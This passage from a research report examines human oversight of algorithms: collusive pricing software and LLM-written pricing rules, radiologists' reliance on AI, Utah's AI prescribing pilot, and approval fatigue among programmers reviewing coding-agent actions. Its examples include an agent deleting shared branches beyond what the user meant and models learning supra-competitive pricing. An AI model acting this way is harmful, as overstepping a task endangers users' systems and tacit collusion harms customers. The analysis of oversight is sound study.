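A seller facing this algorithm can keep charging 4 and earn 120 in every round. Alternatively, the seller can charge 3 once and earn 180. The algorithm then charges 1, and if the seller does too, both earn 30 before returning to 4. The two plans differ only in the first two rounds. Let δ be the weight that the seller puts on the second round's profit, which here is the chance that the round takes place. Keeping to 4 pays when

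120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ

which simplifies to 90δ ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 2/3. In the experiment δ was 0.95, so keeping to 4 was worth 234 over the two rounds and undercutting was worth 208.5. A price cut was therefore a mistake for anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible.

### More control, more users and lower prices

Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. The table shows how this share changed between the first and last games. The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices.

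| Group | Users, first game | Users, last game | Market price, first game | Market price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 70% | 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Advice | 86% | 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

As in the forecasting experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm they could override. Across all five games, 83% of the advice group used it, compared with 53% of the full-delegation group. Use declined in both groups as participants gained experience.

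Normann and colleagues expected the algorithm to raise prices. It did so at first under full delegation, but by the last game prices in both algorithm groups were below those of people who had no algorithm. The evidence for this is strong in the advice group but weaker under full delegation, where the difference is significant in only one of the researchers' two statistical tests.

This is partly because people without an algorithm learned to collude by themselves, and their prices rose from game to game. The algorithm disrupted this learning in the other two groups.

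### Undercutting at a loss

When both sellers delegated fully, the price stayed at 4 throughout. But after the first game, both sellers did so in only about a quarter of markets. In about half of markets, one seller used the algorithm and the other set prices by hand.

Some of the sellers who priced by hand learned to exploit the algorithm. They charged 3 while it charged 4, matched its price of 1 in the next round so that it would return to 4, and then undercut it again. Their earnings alternated between 180 and 30, an average of 105, which was less than the 120 they would have earned by keeping their price at 4. The rival who had delegated pricing to the algorithm alternated between 0 and 30, an average of 15.

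This pattern appeared in 44 of 127 mixed markets. Algorithm users in those markets earned about 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. On average, participants still did better by delegating, whatever their rival did. But someone who had just been undercut round after round might not have thought so, and Normann and colleagues believe such experiences discouraged people from delegating again.

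They also argue that the undercutters wanted to beat their rivals and were willing to earn less to do so, since the participants had practised against the algorithm and knew that cooperation earned more. Another experiment they cite makes this less certain. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play a similar game against a robot whose strategy they knew. No other person stood to lose, yet most participants still broke off cooperation too often. Some of the undercutting in the pricing experiment may therefore have been a mistake, perhaps because 180 looks so attractive next to 120.

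### Advice that people half followed

In the advice group, overrides caused the trouble. Suppose one seller has cut the price and the algorithm advises both to charge 1. A seller who dislikes price wars might charge 4 instead, to show the other seller that they want to end the conflict. But the algorithm advises 4 again only after both sellers have charged 1, so this override leads to another round of advice to charge 1.

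Participants charged more than the algorithm advised in 32% to 43% of the rounds in which it recommended a price of 1. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed the advice between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. After the first price war in a game, only 37% followed the first recommendation to return to 4. Two sellers who took the algorithm's advice earned about 69 each per round, while two who delegated fully earned 120.

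The right to override therefore had a different effect here than in the forecasting experiments. A slightly adjusted forecast is still mostly the model's, but a strategy of retaliation and forgiveness can fail altogether if people skip some of its steps, especially if they don't know what a step is for. A vendor that measured success by adoption would have preferred the advice version, even though its users earned less when both sellers adopted it.

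Overrides also made the algorithm harder for rivals to recognise. After each game, participants estimated the chance that their rival had used it. Under full delegation, the average estimate was 81% when the rival had used it and 38% when the rival hadn't. In the advice group, the averages were 59% and 46%. Recognition matters because retaliation deters price cuts only if the other seller can tell it is retaliation.

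### How much the participants knew

The experiment provides little evidence about opacity, because participants knew a good deal about the algorithm. The researchers told them that it aimed to maximise their long-run profit, that it responded to the last round's prices and that competitors could not exploit it. Participants also saw how it behaved in 15 practice rounds against it, although they weren't given its four-line strategy.

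They also saw average profits from an earlier experiment in which the researchers had decided who would use the algorithm. Sellers earned 2,120 each when both used it and 1,313 each when neither did. When only one used it, that seller earned 1,190 and the other earned 1,577. On these figures, a seller who thinks there is at least a 19% chance that the rival will use the algorithm should expect to earn more by using it too.

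Many participants refused the algorithm even though it had a published record. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites research suggesting that people may avoid even successful algorithms because they see them as black boxes. The pricing experiment can't test this, since everyone who could use the algorithm received the same information. A version that hid the algorithm's purpose and record from half of the participants could test it.

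### Profit from not competing

A firm that buys pricing software may know much less. A shop owner might set the software to maximise long-run profit and see margins rise over the next year. The software may have become better at predicting demand, or it and a competitor's software may have learned that neither gains by cutting prices. The owner's accounts would look the same in both cases. In the second case, the price log might show long periods at 4 and an occasional drop to 1. Those drops would keep the price at 4 the rest of the time, but the owner could easily mistake them for a glitch or a burst of competition.

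The concern grew out of simulations. Calvano and co-authors reported in 2020 that Q-learning algorithms competing in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. Critics object that such algorithms learn too slowly to do this in a real market, but that objection is weaker if a vendor trains the algorithm in simulation first, as the researchers did for the laboratory market.

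There is also some evidence from a real market. Assad and co-authors (2024) studied German petrol stations, inferring from changes in pricing behaviour which ones had adopted algorithms. According to Normann and colleagues' summary, margins were significantly higher where both stations in a two-station market used an algorithm, but similar to those under human pricing where only one did. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a single user should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition, though it doesn't show whether the owners knew about this effect.

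An owner can test pricing software for retaliation without understanding how it works, for example by entering an invented history in which a competitor has just cut its price from 4 to 3. A program designed to maximize only the next round's profit would charge 2, which would earn 120 if the competitor stayed at 3. The laboratory algorithm charges 1, which can earn at most 60. Giving up profit after a competitor's price cut and later returning to a high price is a sign of retaliation. More complex software might react only to patterns over many days, so a single test could miss the retaliation.

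### High prices from rules that sellers can read

People can miss how software affects competition even when the software isn't opaque. Many online sellers use "repricers", which follow simple if-then rules that the seller sets on a dashboard. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues had 966 people write such rules for a simulated market. Two sellers competed over 50 periods at prices from 2 to 10, and the seller with the lower price made the sale. Each participant chose a starting price, a rule to follow after making a sale and a rule to follow after missing one. They could revise these only between games.

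With a plain dashboard, the market price averaged 3.43. A short message that warned against price wars and encouraged long-run profit raised it to about 4.13. A further version explained that both sellers would earn more if they matched each other's prices, starting at 10, and offered a button that filled in this strategy. This raised the price to about 5.28. Access to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference.

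The messages and buttons resemble features of commercial repricers, whose vendors may profit from higher prices through commissions or more loyal customers. They also raised prices when only one of the competing sellers had seen them. When the researchers matched rules written with the button version against rules from the plain dashboard, prices were 0.63 higher than when both rules came from the plain dashboard.

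Prices rose in this experiment and fell in the earlier one, possibly because sellers here couldn't override their rules during a game. They also faced the same rival in all five games, so the comparison doesn't establish the reason. It still suggests that human control is an unreliable safeguard. People's overrides broke up collusion in the earlier experiment, but prices rose in this one even though people wrote every rule themselves. The dashboard influenced the rules they wrote.

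Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models write the rules, instructing them to maximise their own average profit. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people using the plain dashboard. Two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, mostly chose to start with a high price and then match their rival, particularly when they reasoned at length before answering. In a small test with 15 pairs of these reasoning models, including some mixed pairs, the price averaged 5.20, about the same as for people who had the button. A seller could ask such a model for a profitable rule, receive a readable one, and still not realise that the profit comes from avoiding competition.

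### What the law holds the owner to

Competition law in the US and the EU depends heavily on whether firms have coordinated. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which can include looser forms of coordination. Firms that independently watch each other and keep prices high generally break neither rule. The same is probably true of firms whose separately trained algorithms learn to do this without any contact between the firms, but courts have rarely had to decide.

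However, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control, so a firm can't escape liability for an unlawful arrangement by blaming the software.

The legal risk is greater when competitors use the same vendor, because the vendor can coordinate them or pass information between them. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the US Department of Justice argued that competing casino hotels had delegated their pricing to the same provider. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, that hotels don't restrain trade merely by each licensing the same software. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes it easier to bring claims over shared pricing algorithms.

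The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software, which landlords use to set rents, adopted the revenue-maximising price when that price rose but used a lagging average when it fell, so rents would rise faster than they fell. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage keep the feature if it works equally in both directions and users can set it themselves. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this condition may be too narrow, because the dashboard features in their experiment raised prices without favouring increases over decreases.

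An owner who doesn't know why profits have risen may find it easier to deny having agreed to anything, but harder to show that the software set its prices independently. The owner also has little financial reason to find out. Monitoring an agent usually protects the principal from losses, but here customers pay the high prices and the owner profits from them. Unless the law makes the owner pay for collusion, a check that reveals it can only reduce the owner's profit.

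## Doctors who work with AI, and whether their reliance matches its accuracy

An AI's mistakes can harm patients, so doctors have more reason to want to know about them than owners of pricing software, who may profit from not looking too closely. Medicine also offers some of the best evidence on whether people's trust in AI matches its accuracy, because researchers can compare the AI's advice, the doctor's decision and other experts' conclusions about the same patient.

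### Two ways to get reliance wrong

Suppose an AI reports whether each of 100 scans shows a blood clot, and it is right about 90 of them. Two radiologists each follow its advice on 90 scans. Dr Lee rejects the ten wrong answers and so gets every scan right. Dr Novak rejects ten right answers, follows all ten wrong ones, and gets 80 scans right.

Dr Novak and Dr Lee both followed the AI's advice exactly as often as it was right, so their average reliance doesn't show how they differ. To see the difference, researchers can check each case and count two errors separately: following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Dr Novak followed all of the wrong advice and rejected 11% of the right advice, while Dr Lee made neither error.

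As with Zara's managers, agreement alone doesn't show reliance, so researchers also need the doctor's own opinion from before the AI gave its answer.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

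That fall could reflect learning or complacency. If 85% of the AI's positive findings were right, the radiologists were at first rejecting at least 15 correct findings in every hundred, and they had good reason to reject fewer. If only 70% were right, they may have started out rejecting only the false alarms, and by the second year they were accepting at least 18 false alarms in every hundred. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but mortality isn't sensitive enough to show which explanation is right. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so they can't all have been well calibrated unless their patients were very different.

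### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers controlled whether the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In two versions of the experiment, with 68 radiologists in total, the same person read the same X-ray both with and without the AI.

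No definitive test exists for most chest conditions, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists read every case. An abnormality counted as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could be wrong.

The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but never used a clinical history. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it had an 85% chance of assigning the higher probability to the right one, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment would have raised that chance to 88%.

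When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their assessments moved 18% closer to those predictions and took 4% longer, but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. More information would never make someone who used it perfectly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes in how they used the predictions.

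Open distrust doesn't seem to explain this. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

It is easiest to see the mistakes in terms of odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined their own assessment with the AI's:

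reported odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (AI's factor)^0.26

Both exponents would be 1 for an ideal reasoner. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight, with an exponent of 0.26, so an AI signal that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6.

Giving the AI's evidence too little weight wastes information, but it can't make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI, because the radiologist's estimate still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

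An AI's signal provides less evidence when it relies on something the doctor has already seen. For example, if a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist might see a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, while the AI gives a signal that would multiply them by 6 on its own. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 1/9 × 4 × 6 = 24/9, a probability of 73%. But if the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, its signal may add only a factor of 2, making the odds 8/9 and the probability 47%.

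In this example, the radiologists' two mistakes would nearly cancel out. They would treat the AI's factor as 6 but give it so little weight that it had the effect of a factor of 1.6. They would then report a probability of about 44%, close to the correct 47%.

The mistakes don't cancel when the AI's prediction should move the estimate the other way. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow so clear that the AI would normally give a 60% probability for the same condition, but it gives 30%. The radiologist should then lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of what they saw will raise it instead, because only 10% of patients have the condition. In the data, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

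Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what this theory predicts. In the quarter where the theory predicts the AI will help, the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In the 22.5% where treating the signals as independent would move the estimate the wrong way, the AI increased the error by 4.2 points. In the remaining half, where the theory makes no clear prediction, the error rose by 3.2 points. These effects almost exactly cancel, so the average effect is about zero.

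The formula describes behaviour, and the researchers don't claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had wrong beliefs about the AI. It fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried, including a rule in which cautious doctors report whichever probability is higher. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that the overlap between what the person and the AI know affects whether assistance helps or harms.

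About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) re-analyzed the same data and found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. This makes sense, because deciding when to defer requires knowing how often one is wrong.

### What AI can do in 2026

The AI in that experiment was published in 2019 and could only classify images, so its accuracy is now out of date. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

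Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Park's Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (2026) adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right. It also reports the objection that such cases would normally go to specialists or teams, whom the study didn't test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to study the system with real patients.

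The study compared AI with doctors, so it doesn't show how well doctors would use the system's advice, but it suggests that they should rarely reject it. If the percentages for the hard cases applied to the same set of cases, the physician could have been right and the AI wrong in at most 17% of them. Among the cases where only one of the two was right, it would have been the AI at least 79% of the time. A generalist who strongly tends to trust their own judgment would then do more harm by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice.

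### Giving each case to one of them

If doctors can't combine an AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could decide case by case whether the doctor or the AI makes the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of cases for one abnormality, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), weighing diagnostic errors against $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist and the AI together, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

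Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a general way to find the dividing line. Suppose the AI gives a probability x that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and that its probabilities are calibrated, so that answers it rates at 90% turn out to be yes nine times in ten. By choosing the likelier answer, the AI alone is right with probability

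max(x, 1 − x)

Let V(x) be how often people decide correctly after seeing x. The AI should decide whenever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and otherwise a person should.

They tested this on fact-checking, with members of the public judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. When it gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, it was no more accurate than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people who saw that probability did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, which they tried on about 2,000 new participants.

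| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and AI did better than either alone. Once the AI had handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference, because uncertain predictions give them little information.

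These participants underused the AI for a different reason than the radiologists did. They gave its probabilities roughly the right weight but were far too confident in their own information. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their view of the AI. A hospital training its staff would therefore need to find out which problem they had, because telling them how good the AI is won't help if their mistake is overrating themselves.

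Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated how a newer model would change the best division of statements between people and AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access answered 86.4% of the statements correctly alone. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the model's probability and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from the old model. It may also overstate the need for people, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

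In medicine, the dividing line should reflect that a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm. The AI's probabilities must also stay calibrated when patients or scanners change. If radiologists never see the cases on which the AI is confident, nobody will notice when its confidence stops being justified. A hospital could guard against this by sending radiologists a random sample of those cases without the AI's answer, which would also give the hospital two opinions that don't influence each other.

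### Whether explanations help

A hospital might prefer to keep doctors involved in every case and have the AI explain its advice. A useful explanation would help doctors tell right advice from wrong, but a merely persuasive one would make them follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong. Measuring accuracy alone might not reveal this problem.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, a doctor follows 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, and so gets 72 + 6 = 78 answers right. With explanations, the doctor follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong, and gets 81 + 4 = 85 right. The doctor gets more answers right with explanations, but catches only four of the AI's ten mistakes instead of six. Following the AI every time would do better still, with 90 right answers.

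In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite studies in which explanations had little overall effect on accuracy. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested in 2026 helped observers predict a model's answers, but an observer can predict an answer without knowing whether it is correct.

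*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several forms of AI support among 69 physicians. One was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Another, two-factor retrieval, lets doctors check the AI's answer against similar labeled images. With every form of support, physicians did worse on the cases that the AI got wrong. Physicians who never saw its answer also did worse on those cases, presumably because the cases were harder. Without such a comparison group, researchers could blame the AI for errors that doctors would have made anyway.

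On those cases, physicians who saw the AI's answer did about as well as those who didn't, which suggests that they relied on their own judgment instead. Experts scored 20 points lower than non-experts with saliency maps, while scores varied less with expertise when physicians used retrieval. Each group had so few physicians that these differences are only suggestive.

Explanations might be more useful for showing doctors how much of the AI's evidence is new to them. If a saliency map highlights a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, the AI's opinion should count for less than if it highlights something the radiologist missed. Researchers could test this by recording the radiologist's reasons first, then checking whether the map helps them avoid counting the same evidence twice. The right measure would be how often doctors follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, because a map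 that highlights a familiar shadow could also just make them feel more certain.

### Utah loosens its checks in stages

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot will last a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

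The physician can block a bad prescription in the first stage. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream by the time anyone reads the file, so the review can limit harm and measure the error rate but can't prevent the mistake.

Under the 3/n rule from earlier in the report, 100 patients without an error would let the company rule out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 would let it rule out rates above about 0.6%. For the first 100, the company should count errors in what the AI proposed before any physician corrected it.

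These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only a share q of them, the bound becomes 3/(qn). A clean record over 500 patients then rules out error rates above 0.75% if the physician notices 80% of errors, but only rates above 2% if the physician notices 30%. A physician who sees the same photos and answers as the AI may well make the same mistakes, for example by taking another skin condition for acne. As with the radiologists, agreement between two opinions based on the same evidence is weaker support than it seems. Reviewers may also grow less careful after a few hundred good prescriptions.

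Several kinds of harm could escape even a careful review:

- A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not occurring at all among the first 500.
- Some harms take time to appear. A prescription can look correct on the day and still cause lasting irritation, or harm a patient whose circumstances change, such as one who becomes pregnant.
- Errors may be concentrated in one group. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, a clean record rules out only error rates above about 6% for them.
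- A person whom the AI wrongly turns away, or fails to refer to a doctor, receives no prescription for a physician to review.

Following up with patients a few months later would reveal some of these harms, as would examining a sample of the people who didn't receive a prescription.

The weekly sample's weakness is that it can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and a software update raises the share of wrong prescriptions to 5%. There is a 36% chance that the next sample contains no errors. The record of the first 500 patients wouldn't help, because it describes the old software. It would be safer for the physician to go back to approving every prescription after each major update and restart the count.

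## Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents

In the first stage of Utah's pilot, a physician has to approve 100 prescriptions. A programmer who works with a coding agent may have to approve that many actions in a day. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read and edit files and run commands on a computer. To fix a bug, it might search the code, change two files, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

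Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software in this mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it.

To answer an approval prompt well, the programmer has to work out what the command will do, whether the task calls for it and whether anyone could undo it. The prompt may not help much with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects. For example, a programmer who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script approves everything inside the script. Of the 290 reports the study analysed, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved automatically approved actions.

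Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

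### Why a plan gets more scrutiny than a command

Claude Code can also study a task and write a plan before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions.

What a rejection means probably explains part of the difference. When a plan is ready, the programmer can keep planning and tell the software what to change, so many rejections may be requests for a second draft. Programmers may also discover what they want only when they see a proposal, as the household owners did with their thermostats.

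A plan is also easier to judge because it describes the work in roughly the terms the programmer used to ask for it. Someone who wanted a new login page will notice if the plan also replaces the database. The same mistake is harder to see when it is spread over sixty commands, because each command may be a sensible next step. There is also usually only one plan to read, and it arrives when the programmer has nothing else to do on that task. In the earlier inspection model, a plan is more likely than a single command to contain an error, and the reader is more likely to catch it, so a minute spent reading the plan is more useful.

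Reading plans can't fully replace checking actions, though, because a plan can omit the details that make an action harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user asking an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Few people would have objected to "clean up old branches" in a plan. The 39% figure also measures how often people disagree with plans, which may have little to do with how often they catch something dangerous.

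*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the ways to go beyond a yes or no on each action. Flagging irreversible actions would help with the deleted branches.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

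The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a second language model that reviews an agent's actions in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
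| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to spot, though six cases are too few to be sure.

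Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is the study's best evidence of approval fatigue, although some of it could reflect differences between testers with long sessions and those with short ones. But fatigue can't be the main reason people did so badly, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

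The low stakes may explain some of this. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, and will know better which commands could damage it. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

The study also tested only whether reviewers caught dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that its classifier is more selective. A previous version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The second sample is small, but it came from real work, whereas the testers saw commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

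People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these on average. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session lasted only a few minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to keep looking. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with a description of the command's effect in half of the prompts would show how much of the problem comes from the prompts rather than the people reading them.

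### Sessions in which something went wrong

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier.

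However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally relies on the classifier but checks each action by hand on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is as safe as the classifier.

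The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode has the same number of sessions, and 63 in each end in serious harm. If monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 classifier sessions, the percentages will be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe.

The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence, since people and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because programmers who don't have to approve every step can give its agent longer jobs, but only a very large bias could reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. The classifier is probably better at reviewing clearly dangerous commands than a typical programmer clicking through prompts. The study provides much less evidence about how it compares with a specialist who stops to examine one important command.

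### Twenty hours for one catch

The cost of finding a dangerous command by hand depends on how rare such commands are. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that each review takes ten seconds. Both numbers are assumptions, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the first. The second is close to what Yan measured, since participants took an average of 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The attention needed for one catch is then

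time per review ÷ (share of dangerous commands × catch rate)

With the testers' average catch rate, this is 10 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136), or about 73,500 seconds, which is roughly 20 hours.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Commands reviewed per catch | Attention per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan's participants | 1,700 | 5 hours |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | 5,900 | 16 hours |
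| 13.6% | All testers | 7,400 | 20 hours |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 20,000 | 56 hours |

If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, it costs about $2,000 for the average tester to catch one dangerous command. That is a low price for saving a company's customer records, but far too much for saving a file that anyone could restore in a minute. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the cost rises to about $20,000.

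Adding a person behind the classifier takes far more time per dangerous command caught. The testers blocked only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through. At that rate, a person who reviewed every command would stop one extra dangerous command for about every 175,000 reviewed, which would take almost 490 hours.

More prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. In its model, the reviewer has limited attention and each referral uses some of it, so past a certain point the loss in accuracy from extra referrals outweighs the gain in coverage. The result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but the testers' fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with it.

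Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although it has just shown how poorly people review commands. The advice makes sense if the programmer reviews only a few commands, each of which could do great damage, and spends several minutes on each instead of ten seconds.

### From approving to interrupting

Many programmers had stopped approving each step before Anthropic made the classifier the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

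Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes an interruption made for a typical reason. A user asked for a change to a README, the text file that introduces a project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

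Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action in advance (in the loop), while experienced users watch the work and step in when something looks wrong (on the loop).

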